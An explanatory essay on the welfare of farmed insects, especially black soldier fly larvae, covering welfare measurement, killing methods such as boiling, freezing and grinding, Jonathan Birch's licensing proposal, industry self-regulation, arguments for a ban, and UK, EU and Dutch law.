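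Growth and egg production are easier to measure, but they can be misleading about welfare. A farm that starves its adults to speed up egg-laying would score well on productivity. Browning (who worked with Birch on the 2021 review for the UK government) and Veit prefer to find out what the animals themselves choose. Preference tests let an insect choose between two conditions, and motivation tests measure how hard it will work to get something. Researchers could also adapt judgement bias tests to farmed species.

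Existing welfare checklists for farm animals need changes too. Browning and Veit suggest that room to stretch may matter less to an animal with a rigid outer skeleton, while oxygen and humidity may matter more. They are fairly hopeful, because insects may have simpler needs than cattle or chickens and so may be easier to keep well once people know what those needs are.

None of these methods can establish that larvae are sentient. A larva that always crawls to the cooler end of a tray shows which temperature it prefers, but it could do that without feeling anything. The results would still be useful under Birch's framework. One of his reasons for not classing larvae as sentience candidates is that people know too little to design sensible precautions for them, and research on temperature, density and feed is slowly providing that knowledge.

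### Boiling, steaming and freezing

In Proposal 21, Birch argues that it is proportionate to ban slaughter methods that could make an animal's death longer and more painful than it has to be. His example is boiling an animal that nobody has stunned. As worded, the proposal applies only to sentience candidates, so it covers crickets killed as adults but not fly larvae or mealworms. But Birch also wants codes of good practice to rule out extreme methods on insect farms, which could give larvae some protection.

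His objection to boiling comes mainly from work on crustaceans, in which researchers recorded intense nervous activity for up to two and a half minutes after the animals entered boiling water. This evidence applies less well to a larva weighing a fifth of a gram, because heat reaches its nervous system much faster. Barrett and colleagues place boiling among the three methods most likely to be humane for black soldier fly larvae, along with liquid nitrogen and grinding. They expect boiling to cause severe pain, if larvae feel pain, but only very briefly.

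They based this ranking on how fast each method should work, not on measurements. Practice on farms could easily be worse, because a large batch of cold larvae lowers the temperature of the water and some producers may use cooler water to save energy. Adults can also fly away from the surface, so Barrett and colleagues recommend anaesthetising them first.

Steaming raises the same question of speed. Birch cites the website of Ÿnsect, which in 2023 described insects as "rapidly steamed using water vapor" and called this humane without giving evidence. The claim could be true, but to support it a company would need to publish how long larvae keep responding after the steam reaches them.

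The evidence that freezing reduces insects' suffering is poor, though many people think of it as gentle. British insect farmers have told researchers that they chose it for moral reasons, because it resembles the natural cooling of night or winter, according to *Towards Bioethical and Functional Standards in the Slaughter Methods of Edible Insects* (Sánchez-Velázquez and Hernández-Álvarez, 2026). A report for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization also listed freezing among the methods that would reduce suffering. Cold slows insects down but has no known painkilling effect. Adult honeybees kept moving for up to a minute at −80°C, and after ten minutes at −20°C only 76 per cent were dead. Nobody had timed the freezing of black soldier fly larvae when Barrett and colleagues wrote their review. Liquid nitrogen, at −196°C, should be far quicker than a freezer.

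### Grinding

Birch tentatively favours shredding, since it at least destroys the brain quickly. In 2024 Meghan Barrett and seven colleagues tested how quickly shredding kills black soldier fly larvae. They first cut larvae once with a razor blade and poked both halves a second later. Very few had stopped moving, so a machine that only slices larvae in two doesn't kill them at once.

The team then poured larvae into a commercial meat grinder, 500 g at a time. The size of the holes in a plate behind the blade determined how finely the machine ground them. The researchers tried three hole sizes, examined the remains, and used the razor results to estimate how many larvae had died within a second.

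| Hole diameter | Larvae stuck at the blade | Instant death among those that passed through | Instant death overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.55 mm | 15–16% | 99% | 84% |
| 5.5 mm | 10–11% | 85% | 76% |
| 12 mm | 8–9% | 59% | 54% |

The plate with the smallest holes worked best, but with every plate, larvae got stuck at the blade at the end of a run, and only about 3 per cent of these died instantly. The researchers therefore recommended pushing filler, such as vegetables or dead larvae, through the machine after the last live ones. They expected 99 per cent of larvae to die instantly with this step, though they had not tested it.

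A later experiment on mealworms did test a filler. With the smallest holes, 96 per cent of the larvae died instantly, compared with 73 per cent under the worst combination of settings. Rethink Priorities, which funded the work, calculates that 11 to 21 billion larvae a year would still not die instantly if every mealworm farm used the best settings.

Both experiments used movement as the sign of life. Nerves outside the brain can make a severed body move, so some larvae counted as alive may already have been unable to feel anything. Other harm was not counted. The black soldier fly larvae spent nearly four seconds in the machine, and about 6 per cent of those left in the tube before the blade had visible injuries. Farms use much larger machines, and the researchers advise each producer to test its own machines.

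Sánchez-Velázquez and Hernández-Álvarez conclude that no method has proved best for all insects. They call for separate standards for each species and life stage, based on how long the animals take to stop responding and die. They are open to boiling if it kills fast enough, and suggest that extreme heat might disable an insect's heat-sensing proteins before these send much of a signal. But in the 2026 heat experiment, nearly all black soldier fly larvae still responded to a probe above 66°C, so any such effect would have to begin at higher temperatures.

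The killing method also affects product quality. A brief dip in boiling water stops the enzymes that break down fat, whereas grinding without prompt heating or drying produces some of the worst quality. Speed of death has been measured best for grinding, so a producer may have to combine it with another step. Sánchez-Velázquez and Hernández-Álvarez see promise in stunning insects with carbon dioxide and then boiling them briefly. But carbon dioxide may distress insects, and its effects vary between species and life stages, so researchers would need to test that combination on each kind of larva as well.

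## Licensing, voluntary standards or a ban: positions and laws

Insect farms are mostly free to ignore researchers' recommendations on stocking densities, feeds and killing methods. Birch's Proposal 19 would require companies to get a licence to farm any sentience candidate or investigation priority that welfare regulations do not yet cover, a category that includes insects. To get the licence, a company would have to sign up to a code of good practice (a written welfare standard for keeping and killing the species) and pay for the underlying research if nobody had done it. Birch proposes a parallel licence for companies whose work risks creating AI systems that are sentience candidates.

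### How the licence would work

Suppose a British company wants to raise black soldier fly larvae on brewers' grain and sell them as fish feed. Before selling anything, it applies to the licensor, which Birch suggests should be the environment department, Defra. If a recognised code for the species already exists, the company pledges to follow it. If not, Defra commissions independent experts to write one, and the company pays for the work, probably tens of thousands of pounds.

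The experts get full access to the farm and can require changes. On present evidence, they might tell this company to keep two larvae per square centimetre instead of four, to feed its breeding adults, and to push filler through its grinder after the last live larvae. Halving the density would be expensive because the same number of larvae would need twice the tray area. Defra then publishes the code, though the company can ask Defra to leave out commercially sensitive details. Once licensed, the company must let inspectors check that it is following the code.

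Birch borrows the idea from drug regulation, in which manufacturers pay for the trials that show a drug is safe. But experts can't judge welfare by testing the finished product, so they have to look at how the animals live and die. Birch doesn't trust producers to do this themselves. He has heard people in the shellfish industry defend removing a female shrimp's eyestalk to make her breed (eyestalk ablation) on the grounds that nobody has proved it causes suffering. By that standard, a farm could continue almost any practice, since proof may be impossible.

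The scheme covers investigation priorities because it would otherwise miss nearly all farmed flies and mealworms, which die as larvae. The licence requires a code of precautions, but Birch thinks people know too little about larvae to design precautions for them. He relies on company-funded research to supply the missing knowledge. He also wants codes in place before products go on sale, and research on a little-studied species could take years, so for some species the licence would begin as a temporary ban. This is less of a problem for black soldier flies, because researchers can already offer provisional advice.

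Birch describes a scheme for new farms, so the largest producers would be exempt unless legislators extended it to existing ones. The first company to farm a species would also pay for a code that its competitors could then adopt for free, though charging later applicants a fee would spread the cost.

### Cost and relocation

Birch expects companies to object that experts may demand changes that companies cannot afford. In his example, experts tell a shrimp breeder to stop eyestalk ablation, and the breeder says this would put it out of business. The experts point to farms that seem to manage without it, but the breeder answers that there are too few of these to make the change a reasonable commercial risk. Birch also expects critics to say that a burdensome scheme stifles innovation and drives companies to countries with lower standards.

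Birch replies that governments should favour innovation that doesn't create serious welfare risks, so he sees no good reason to protect innovation that does. He would ask a citizens' panel to help strike the balance when the government designs the licensing scheme, but not to rule on individual licences.

This deals better with innovation than with relocation. If a company moves abroad and farms the same larvae with fewer precautions, the animals are worse off and the country loses the business. A government could reduce the risk by applying the licence to imports, a natural extension of Birch's version, which already requires companies to obtain approval to sell their products. Writing a code would cost less than 1 per cent as much as Volare's €15 million plant in Finland, so that expense is unlikely to drive away a large producer. It would matter more to a small start-up, and for any company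 the changes the code required could cost far more than writing it.

### Why Birch would ban octopus farming

Birch thinks a ban on insect farming would be disproportionate, mainly because it would be inconsistent. He thinks anyone who accepts farming mammals and birds under welfare standards should also accept farming insects under equivalent standards.

Birch makes an exception for octopuses, which companies in Spain, Japan and elsewhere were trying to farm when he wrote. Octopuses are nearly always solitary and become aggressive around each other. Their soft skin injures easily, and under stress they sometimes eat their own arms. Aquariums give each octopus its own tank, with shelter and mental stimulation. An honest code would have to require the same of farms, and Birch doubts that any farm could make money that way. Octopuses also eat other sea animals, so farming them lacks the environmental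 benefit that he thinks could justify cautiously permitting insect farming.

The case for allowing insect farming is therefore conditional. Black soldier fly larvae naturally gather in groups, so a decent code of practice seems affordable. If research showed that they needed conditions no farm could pay for, the same reasoning would support banning their farming too.

The environmental benefit is also less certain, because Birch has in mind insects that eat human food waste, and EU law limits which waste farms can use. Zięty, Zębek and colleagues (2026) explain in *Identification of Legal Barriers to the Rearing and Processing of Insects* that farms cannot raise insects for food or feed on catering waste or manure. They can use plant by-products and some unsold food, including products that contain milk or eggs.

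### The industry's case for voluntary standards

The International Platform of Insects for Food and Feed (IPIFF), which represents European producers, asks its members to follow voluntary welfare principles. IPIFF's *Ensuring High Standards of Animal Welfare in Insect Production* (2022) adapts the "five freedoms" used for other livestock: freedom from hunger and thirst, from discomfort, from pain, injury or disease, and from fear and distress, and freedom to behave normally. IPIFF wants any new law to be based on science and to respect the "technical realities" of production. It argues that such rules are hard to write because scientists don't know enough about whether insects feel pain, and at which life stages, and it calls for more research funding.

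Birch accepts that the gaps in knowledge are large. Under IPIFF's approach, farming goes ahead while researchers look for evidence, whereas Birch would make companies pay for the research and keep their products off the market until a code exists.

Producers also argue that good welfare is largely good for business. Innovafeed, a French company that farms black soldier flies, presents high density in its *Animal Welfare Commitments* (2023) as a way of letting larvae behave naturally. Zięty and colleagues think the most efficient production conditions probably also meet insects' welfare needs. Birch partly agrees. In *Insect welfare matters and the UK can lead the world*, an article for the trade magazine Food Manufacture, he calls good welfare "win-win-win" for animals, consumers and producers, who lose money when animals are stressed and unhealthy.

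The argument works for overheating and disease, which kill larvae before a farm can sell them. It fails where a farm gains from bad treatment or loses nothing by it. Withholding food from breeding flies saves money, and Birch complains in the same article that companies have been reluctant to provide even sugar solution. A slow death may cost the producer nothing once a larva has reached full weight. Natural crowding doesn't justify farm densities either, because farmed larvae, unlike wild ones, can't crawl away when it gets too hot.

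Some producers take welfare seriously but would rather regulate themselves. Christopher Warburton, chief science officer of the Canadian black soldier fly company Entosystem, expects the industry to do so, according to Donovan (2024), in *Is It Time to Care About Insect Welfare?* He worries about how welfare measures would affect the business, and about what regulation would imply for insects elsewhere in agriculture. Bob Fischer told Donovan that some producers are doing their best, but that nothing stops the others from simply maximising production.

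In Britain, the Royal Entomological Society and the UK Edible Insects Association are developing voluntary codes for house crickets, yellow mealworms and black soldier flies. Faunalytics' *Do Captive Insect Welfare Regulations Exist?* describes general standards for all captive insects as nearly impossible because the species vary so much. Writing one code per species is sensible, since farms concentrate on only a few.

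These codes could achieve much of what Birch's licence is meant to achieve if companies adopted them and let outsiders check that they were followed. They could also weaken the licence, because Birch would let a company pledge to follow an existing code that is recognised as the industry standard. If the government recognised a code that a trade association had helped to write, the scheme would lose the independence he considers essential. Defra could avoid this by asking independent experts to review the code first.

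Secrecy is another problem with leaving welfare to companies. The Dutch campaign group Wakker Dier reports in *De insectenindustrie* (2025) that Protix's welfare statement promises good feed, an ideal climate, death in a fraction of a second and "a little love and attention", but that the company would not explain what these promises mean in practice. Birch's experts could find out, but the public might still learn little, because a company could ask Defra to withhold the larval density or details of the killing process as commercially sensitive.

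### The case for a ban

Jeff Sebo and Jason Schukraft oppose building the industry at all. The number of animals involved is a strong reason to take that position seriously. Wakker Dier estimates that Protix produced 70 billion larvae in 2023, while Dutch slaughterhouses killed 529 million chickens, pigs and cows. If each larva had a 1 per cent chance of being sentient, the expected number of sentient larvae would be 700 million, which is more than the number of chickens, pigs and cows killed.

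That comparison counts every animal equally. A larva at Protix lives for about 18 days, and any suffering it has may be much milder than a pig's. Still, a welfare code could only make the lives and deaths of billions of farmed larvae less bad, while a ban would prevent those farms from raising them.

Birch's appeal to consistency has no force against people who also oppose chicken and pig farming. Even people who accept the appeal could reasonably treat a new industry differently. Few jobs and almost nobody's diet depend on insect farms, so a ban would cause much less disruption now than after decades of growth. A panel could plausibly accept that as a reason to find that a ban passes Birch's consistency test.

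A ban would give companies at least as strong a reason to move abroad as a licence would. Fish farms might also replace insect meal with fishmeal, which could mean catching more wild fish. How much these drawbacks matter depends partly on whether insect farming delivers the environmental benefits that companies claim. Eurogroup for Animals' *Insect farming* (2024) disputes those claims and raises concerns about biosecurity and food security as well as welfare. If its criticisms are right, the case for Birch's cautious permission is weaker.

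Wakker Dier's position is between a licence and a ban. It wants the industry to stop growing until insects have proper legal protection and companies account for what they do. It would also let farms keep an insect only if independent research has shown how to keep it humanely at every stage of life. Birch asks for less, since his experts could write a code from the best available evidence and revise it later. A black soldier fly farm could plausibly qualify for Birch's licence today but fail Wakker Dier's test.

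### Carruthers and the moral claims of insects

If Carruthers is right that invertebrates have no direct moral claim on people, all these proposals are mistaken. In 2007 he granted that invertebrates have beliefs and desires, make simple plans and can be frustrated, but still held that "it is not wrong to take no account of their suffering". He called the opposite view a serious moral perversion and suspected that most ordinary people would agree with him. This disagreement is about what people owe to animals that suffer, so better experiments on crickets would not settle it.

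Birch replies that his own fixed point is the duty to avoid causing gratuitous suffering to any sentient being, but this sets one conviction against another. He makes more progress by treating Carruthers's remark about ordinary people as a prediction that a citizens' panel could test. Birch expects any informed panel, anywhere in the world, to put some limits on how people treat animals. If a panel allowed people to torture octopuses without limit, he would accept its verdict for public policy, though not in his own life.

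His prediction is more convincing about octopuses than about fly larvae. A panel could condemn torturing octopuses and still refuse to make companies pay to kill larvae faster. Its vote would also be evidence only of what its members believe after deliberating, and Carruthers could reply that they were wrong.

### British law

The Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 places duties on the government, so adding insects to it would not directly oblige farms to do anything. The Animal Welfare Act 2006 matters more to farms because it requires people to look after the animals they keep and prohibits cruelty. It covers only vertebrates, but ministers can extend it to invertebrates by regulation. According to the Animal Sentience Committee's *welfare implications of legislative differences in the definition of ‘animals’*, it also excludes larval forms. If ministers extended it to insects without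 including larvae, it would protect adult crickets but not most farmed flies and mealworms.

The written rules on killing offer more protection. In England, anyone who kills an animal, including an invertebrate, must not cause it avoidable pain, distress or suffering, and must have the skill to kill it humanely. But the committee points out that there is no guidance on what this means for invertebrates. Birch thinks the law is so ambiguous that a prosecution is unlikely even for boiling a crab alive. The law is clearer for zoo insects, because the Zoo Licensing Act 1981 explicitly counts insects as animals.

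The committee, which the Sentience Act created to help hold the government to account, set out these inconsistencies in a letter dated 8 January 2026. It recommended that older laws adopt the Sentience Act's definition of an animal, which would extend several of them to octopuses and crabs but not to insects. It also noted a growing debate about which species and developmental stages are sentient, including among insects, and asked for a clear process for reviewing the evidence.

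On 26 November 2026, 126 academics and professionals supported both requests in an open letter to Defra ministers, reproduced in Veit (2026), *Open Letter to the UK Govenment*. Ministers can already add animals to the Sentience Act through secondary legislation, but the signatories point out that no standing process determines when they should consider it. In its animal welfare strategy of December 2025, the government promised to draw on expert committees but did not specify how they would identify and review evidence about new groups of animals. The letter cites the New York Declaration on insects but does not ask ministers to add insects to the Act.

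The request is modest, but it would fix a weakness in the current approach. A campaign prompted the 2021 review of crabs and octopuses, and without a regular process, evidence about insects could accumulate for years before any official had to assess it.

### European and Dutch law

EU law classes insects as farmed animals in its rules on what they can be fed, but not in its welfare rules. Directive 98/58/EC, which sets minimum welfare standards for farmed animals, excludes "any invertebrate animal". It contains no exception for live cephalopods, although Zięty and colleagues mention one. They also describe how the EU once required processed animal protein in fish feed to come from slaughterhouses with detailed welfare protocols. The EU dropped that condition for insects because insect farms could not meet it, and has not replaced it with a welfare rule for insects.

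Poore (2026) argues in *Defining a Farmed Animal* that legal definitions of farmed animals often rely on arbitrary lists, and that protection should depend on an animal's capacity for good and bad experiences. The criticism applies to the EU's treatment of insects, but legislators who adopted Poore's principle would still have to decide what to do when they are unsure whether an animal has that capacity.

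The European Commission is revising its welfare laws, but its announced timetable doesn't cover insects, so they are unlikely to get their own rules soon. In July 2026 the Commission promised new rules for laying hens and broiler chickens by the end of the year and for pigs by July 2027, according to Økologisk Nu's *Animal lovers rejoice after “historic victory”* (2026). FarmingUK's *EU egg producers could have until 2040 to abandon cages* (2026) reports a leaked plan for a 12-year transition to cage-free eggs. On 25 November the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission should have set a new timetable after missing its 2023 deadline for proposing a ban on cages. The Commission had promised that proposal in response to a petition signed by nearly 1.4 million people, but its July timetable still left out ducks and rabbits.

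No country appears to have adopted the kind of licence Birch proposes. The Netherlands comes closest. Dutch law prohibits farming an animal unless the government has listed its species or granted an exemption. The Staatsblad's *Besluit van 13 december 2021 tot wijziging van het Besluit diergeneeskundigen* (2021) lists 29 kinds of insect, including house crickets and mealworms, but not the black soldier fly, so companies have needed individual exemptions to farm it.

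The Netherlands Enterprise Agency (RVO) granted one of these exemptions for five years in its *Beslissing aanvraag* (2021). It considered the risks to plants, wildlife and public health, and covered welfare in a few lines. It found the housing and feed optimal for the fly's development, noted that the company could kill larvae by freezing if it later sold them dead, and concluded that the insects' welfare was sufficiently assured. It cited no evidence that freezing is humane. The company had to send in specimens for identification and report certain changes and new risks, but none of the conditions concerned welfare.

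RVO's *Besluit verlenging productiedieren* (2021) renewed Protix's exemption until March 2026, again without welfare conditions. RVO (2023) considered welfare sufficiently assured at ProSect, which works only with larvae. These exemptions let officials examine a farm's plans before it starts, which is part of what Birch wants, but they don't include a welfare code that inspectors could enforce.

The Dutch decree of 2021 extended to insects only one of the general rules it dealt with, the duty to stop animals escaping, although Zięty and colleagues credit the Netherlands with welfare rules for insects. The government said its changes to the insect list were not intended to protect the welfare of the insects it removed from the list. Wakker Dier reports that the government does not register which companies farm insects, though 72 farms were operating or starting up in 2023.
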